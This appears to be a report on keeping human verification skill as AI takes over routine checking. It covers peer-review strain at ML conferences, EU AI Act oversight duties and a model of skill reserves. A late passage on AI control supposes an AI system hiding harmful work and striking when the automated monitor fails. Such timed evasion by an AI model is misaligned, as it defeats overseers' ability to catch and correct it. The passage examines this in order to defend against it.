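If AI reviews are as good as King and Worthington found, they could largely end the shortage of reviewing hours, at least for finding errors. ICLR's organisers argue that people must still decide whether a result is important, which they see as a matter of a research community's taste. That decision falls mainly to area chairs, who were already scarcer than reviewers. Junior researchers also learn to judge papers partly by reviewing them, so a conference that stopped asking them to review might later struggle to find area chairs.

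### Separate rules for a shared pool

The conferences have adopted versions of most of Ostrom's principles within a few years, but nearly all of them are incomplete.

| Design principle | What conferences do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Reciprocal reviewers need a record of publication | Almost anyone can submit |
| Benefits match contributions | Authors owe reviews | At ICLR, 20 papers carry the same minimum duty as three |
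| Collective choice | Organisers consult authors and reviewers | Organisers make the final decision |
| Monitoring | Area chairs and software check reviews | Area chairs are overloaded, and care is hard to measure |
| Graduated sanctions | NeurIPS withholds reviews for lateness and rejects papers for gross negligence | ICML rejected papers for a first breach |
| Conflict resolution | ICLR let authors appeal when it rejected papers over invented references | Organisers both impose penalties and settle disputes |
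| Right to organise | Each conference writes its own rules | Little |
| Nested enterprises | Conferences copy one another's rules and share some results | No joint limit on submissions |

The lack of nesting may matter most, because the conferences draw on many of the same reviewers. An author who reaches the submission limit at ICLR can send the next paper to ICML. In 2026, ICLR rejected 8,408 papers after review and authors withdrew another 5,042, and each of these can need a new set of reviews elsewhere. ICLR's organisers mention junior researchers resubmitting a backlog of good papers after poor reviews, so careless reviewing at one conference adds to the work at the next.

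A joint limit would need a shared record of who has submitted and who has reviewed. Part of that record already exists, because researchers keep the same OpenReview profile from one conference to another, as NeurIPS notes. The conferences could use those profiles to count each person's papers and completed reviews over a year.

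## Proposals for keeping unaided checking skill where AI does the routine work

Airlines, hospitals and research conferences each have their own ways of keeping checkers competent, with mixed results. The European Union's AI Act will require competent human overseers in many more kinds of work, but it does not specify how organisations should keep them competent once AI does the routine part. Proposals for doing so include AI-free practice, unaided tests and a calculated reserve of skill. All cost money, and in some work a machine can do the checking better than a person.

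### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main human oversight duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or serves as a safety component in a regulated product. Article 14 requires the companies that make these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override their output and stop them (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*). The design must also help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

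The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give those people the support they need.

Ensuring competence may be a continuing duty, because an overseer who has lost the ability to spot errors arguably is no longer competent. But neither article sets a minimum amount of practice or requires anyone to test overseers without the AI. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams preparing for the law point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough.

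"Competence" could also mean several things. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of oversight. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails, so they need to know what is happening at that moment. Error detection means noticing that an output is wrong while the system appears to be working. The third form, which they call synergy, also requires the overseer to leave correct outputs alone. Someone could take over well from a failed system and still miss a plausible mistake, so a single test of competence would not cover all three.

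These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also softened a related duty, so organisations must take measures to support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

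By October 2026, only the quality management standard for high-risk systems had come out. The other standards could still include tests for overseers, but the standards are about AI systems, and overseers' skill depends mostly on their employers.

### AI-free practice, credentials and subsidies

Lovett suggests remedies at the level of the organisation, the professional association and the state. He calls them hypotheses, since nobody has shown that they are necessary or that they would work.

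An organisation could keep AI away from novices until they have completed certain stages of training, set aside AI-free time for practice, or have people work alone for a minimum period before they use AI. It could also change how the AI helps. Lovett cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI system phrased its explanations as questions than when it simply explained. The experiment measured accuracy only during the session, so it doesn't show a lasting gain in skill. People may continue to do some of the teaching even without a rule, since respondents in a survey of 860 software developers by Choudhuri and colleagues resisted using AI for mentoring.

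A firm can start these practices right away, but it alone pays for them, so it will tend to maintain the skill it needs and neglect the rest of the profession's pool of expertise.

Professional associations could offer tiered voluntary credentials, one for people who have shown they can do the work unaided and another for those competent with AI. Clients could then choose between them, and nobody would lose the right to practise. Associations could also include periodic AI-free tests in their continuing education requirements. Lovett does not think every practitioner needs the unaided skill, only enough of them to check AI output properly. He wants associations to try different arrangements and copy the ones that succeed, because Ostrom found that lasting rules grew out of local experiments.

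A voluntary credential works only if clients will pay more for it, and they have little reason to while AI-assisted work looks just as good. An insurer or regulator could require it, as many American hospitals do with specialty certification, but practitioners would probably object to the cost, as American doctors did.

Lovett suggests that governments subsidise training in occupations where AI has removed the work that used to pay for it, give tax credits to firms that keep training novices, and offer grants to associations that experiment. He prefers investment to prohibition, though he would extend existing safety regulation where it already covers human oversight. He argues that governments have their own interest in doing this, because a country can't outsource its critical infrastructure or cybersecurity in a crisis, and defence companies recruit from the same pool of software engineers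 as other employers.

Public money would overcome free riding among firms but, like a levy grant, it would need to depend on some test of what trainees can do. Lovett doesn't specify how much unaided skill a profession or organisation needs.

### How a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

In September 2026, Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, published a model that gives one way to calculate this. It describes an organisation whose staff look for a specified kind of error with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails.

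The model expresses their verification capacity as sensitivity, a standard measure of how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work. Counting the errors a reviewer catches is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches them all. Sensitivity, written *d′*, also takes account of false alarms:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 5 per cent becomes −1.645. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound work has a sensitivity of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound work at the same rate has a sensitivity of 0, no matter how many errors they catch.

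If the reviewer and the checker provide independent evidence, their contributions add up once sensitivity is squared:

*d′*² = basic evidence + human skill + checker

Gan and Gan set the evidence that anyone would notice without special training at 0.25. They compare three checkers, which add 2.25, 6.25 and 16 on the same scale, and hold false alarms at 5 per cent. The first unit of human skill raises detection from 47 to 59 per cent with the poorest checker, but only from 99.1 to 99.4 per cent with the best. An organisation therefore gains less from paying people to practise while the checker works if the checker is already good.

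Skill still matters a great deal when the checker fails, but in the model a working checker has only a 3 per cent chance of failing in the next period. The organisation decides how much practice to provide by weighing its cost against all the harm it expects from missed errors. The table gives the simulated results after a long spell without a failure.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After 5 periods of failure | After 10 periods |
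|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker catches nearly all errors while the checker works, but just over one in five once it fails. People with no special training would do only slightly worse, catching 12.6 per cent.

Gan and Gan chose the parameters behind these figures for illustration, so the figures show that the effect is possible but not how large it is in any real workplace. The recovery in the last two columns may be too fast, because training in this simulation starts to help in the next period.

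The organisation in the table bears all the harm from its errors, so it isn't neglecting a danger to other people. An organisation that bore only 30 per cent of the harm would keep much less skill. With the middle checker, it would catch 23 per cent of errors at the start of a failure instead of 50 per cent.

The result also depends on the assumption that skill and software are substitutes. If the software flags suspicious places that only an expert can interpret, better software could make expertise more valuable. The studies of pilots and colonoscopy are consistent with the model but cannot confirm it, because none of them traces the effect of a better tool on practice and then on skill. Gan and Gan propose a trial that could, in which teams would receive a checking tool in random order and take repeated tests without it. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get extra training to see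 whether it prevented a decline in skill.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation may plan to retrain its staff if the checker fails, but that does nothing for the decisions it has to make before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill it needs at the start. If a share *q* of skill survives each period and new training first helps after *L* periods, then

starting skill = required skill ÷ *q*^(*L*−1)

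Suppose staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, training takes four periods to work, and the organisation needs a skill level of at least 1 throughout. It has to make four decisions before the training works. The first comes before any skill has faded, so skill falls three times by the fourth decision, and staff need a starting level of 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372.

| Decision | Skill if the organisation starts at 1 | Skill if it starts at 1.372 |
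|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The required reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took ten periods to help, the organisation would have to start at 2.58, but trainees already on their way reduce the requirement. If they added 0.1 each period, they would exactly replace the skill that faded, and a starting level of 1 would be enough. A steady intake of novices can therefore replace a large reserve, and losing that intake is another drawback of cutting junior posts.

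The skill level an organisation needs depends on how many errors it wants to catch and how many false alarms it will accept. To find 90 per cent of errors without the checker while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of sound work, it needs a level of 8.31, which is 3.4 times what the organisation with the middle checker keeps. If it accepts false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work, the required level falls to 4.26. Accepting that many false alarms would also raise detection by the organisation with the best checker from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent at the start of a failure. Flagging more work in an emergency can therefore partly make up for a lack of skill, but it delays a lot of sound work.

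### Practice, tests and supervised return

To maintain the reserve, Gan and Gan suggest a three-part rule modelled on the one for American reactor operators. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without the automated tool, take regular unaided tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The minimum would be based on how many errors the organisation needs to catch, whereas most recency-of-practice rules use a round number of hours.

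The tests matter most, because practice might not be enough. The Polish doctors whose unaided detection fell were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Where natural errors are rare, an organisation can plant known errors in work it has already verified. It should also include sound work, so that the test also measures false alarms.

A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could show that a reviewer had only a third of the skill required. It could not detect the loss from a single period without practice, so an organisation would have to combine many people's results or wait for a larger decline. Planted errors also test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

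The same cases can test the checker. If it scores lower on recent work, it may have stopped working properly without anyone noticing, for example because the work has changed since its makers validated it. If people using the checker do worse than its score and their unaided skill would predict, they may be deferring to it when they should disagree.

### Sharing a reserve between organisations

Gan and Gan model a single organisation, but several organisations could share a reserve of experts, and would need fewer in total if their checkers failed at different times. In an invented example, ten organisations each need four experts whenever their checker fails, and each checker fails independently on one day in twenty. Separate reserves would require 40 experts. A shared team of eight could handle two failures at once, which would be enough on about 99 per cent of days.

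Between failures, the team could keep in practice by checking samples of work unaided at all ten organisations. It could also arrive sooner than newly trained staff. If outside help came after two periods instead of four, the starting skill an organisation needs in the earlier example would fall from 1.372 to 1.111.

Most of this advantage disappears if all ten organisations rent the same checker from the same supplier. In a single outage they would need 40 experts at once, and the team of eight could help only two of them. Since an hour spent helping one organisation is unavailable to the others, the members would need to agree in advance on who gets help first.

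Members would have reasons to contribute too little. In Gan and Gan's simulation, for an organisation that bears 30 per cent of the harm, the extra cost of keeping enough skill to catch half of the errors during a failure is 0.030 per period with the poorest checker and 0.190 with the best. The temptation to break a sharing agreement would therefore grow as AI improved. A member could also lend the team people who had lost their skills, which nobody would notice until a failure. Unaided tests for everyone on the team would prevent this.

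Sharing experts works best where the job is much the same everywhere, as in reading medical scans. An expert who has never seen a company's software may need weeks to understand it, and by then the failure may be over.

### When a machine or a pause is enough

There is a good case for letting many checking skills lapse. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker and no routine practice misses 8.8 per cent of errors over the long run, while the one with the poorest checker and the most practice misses 15.0 per cent. The first organisation does worse during failures, but it also has the lowest costs. Requiring it to keep enough skill to catch half of the errors during any failure would raise those costs by about 15 per cent. An organisation whose errors are easy to put right could probably spend that money better elsewhere.

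Gan and Gan accept that the human reserve can be small or even zero if something else, such as a second automated checker, provides protection in time. By their formula, a back-up only about half as informative as the best checker would let staff with no special training catch 90 per cent of errors. The back-up would have to keep working when the first checker failed, and it would have to make different mistakes. Catalini and colleagues doubt that similar AI systems make different mistakes, but an organisation can test for shared ones by giving both checkers the same planted errors.

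Another option is to stop work until the checker is repaired. A bank can suspend loan approvals for a day, but a pilot cannot stop in mid-air. Delay does more harm the longer it lasts, so pausing works best for short failures.

Mathematics has the most complete replacement for human checking. If an AI system writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is valid. A reserve of mathematicians trained to check proofs themselves would add almost nothing. People still need to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but for a long proof that takes far less work than checking every step.

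Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, makes a related distinction for university mathematics between easy, limited checks and checks that take nearly as much skill as doing the work. Osano argues that students should delegate to AI only what they can verify independently, and should learn to construct mathematics themselves before delegating it.

Calculators did not ruin numeracy, and people often cite them as evidence that a skill can safely be given up. Osano replies that pupils had learned the basics first and that a calculator could do only a narrow range of tasks. AI can produce plausible answers across a subject, including wrong ones that a novice would not notice. The proof assistant Lean restores some protection by rejecting invalid proofs, but it can't determine which problems are worth working on or whether a model fits the real world.

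### Judging research without a proof checker

Most professional work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. AI safety research is an example, because people must decide which projects are promising long before anyone knows the results. Some mistakes in AI-written research may also look plausible and take human judgment to find.

Gan and Gan suggest testing people who review AI-written research by planting errors in sound analyses, such as a reversed sign, an unsuitable statistical test, or test data that has leaked into a model's training. This would measure an important part of the job, but not how well reviewers choose which research to pursue.

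The proposals also cover AI systems that might deliberately hide harmful work. One precaution, from a field called AI control, is to have a weaker but trusted model select suspicious outputs for people to audit. Studies of this method have assumed that an audit reveals any attack, so their results would be too optimistic if the auditors were losing their skills. An AI system that waited for the automated monitor to fail would also be acting when people were least prepared. Keeping people's skills above a minimum level at all times would protect against this timing, but not against a kind of attack that nobody had planned for.

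Such a minimum would be hard to meet. To catch 99 per cent of attempts without the monitor, auditors would need more than six times the skill kept by the organisation with the middle checker in the simulation. Human skill alone is therefore a poor defence, even where no machine can replace it, and in Gan and Gan's view more of the protection would have to come from a second check, a delay or a shutdown.

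Future models may judge research better than people do, but somebody would have to check that. One test would be to compare the models' choices with those of experienced researchers. If safety researchers left this judgment to models and stopped practising it themselves, they would lose that test and have to wait years to see which projects succeeded.
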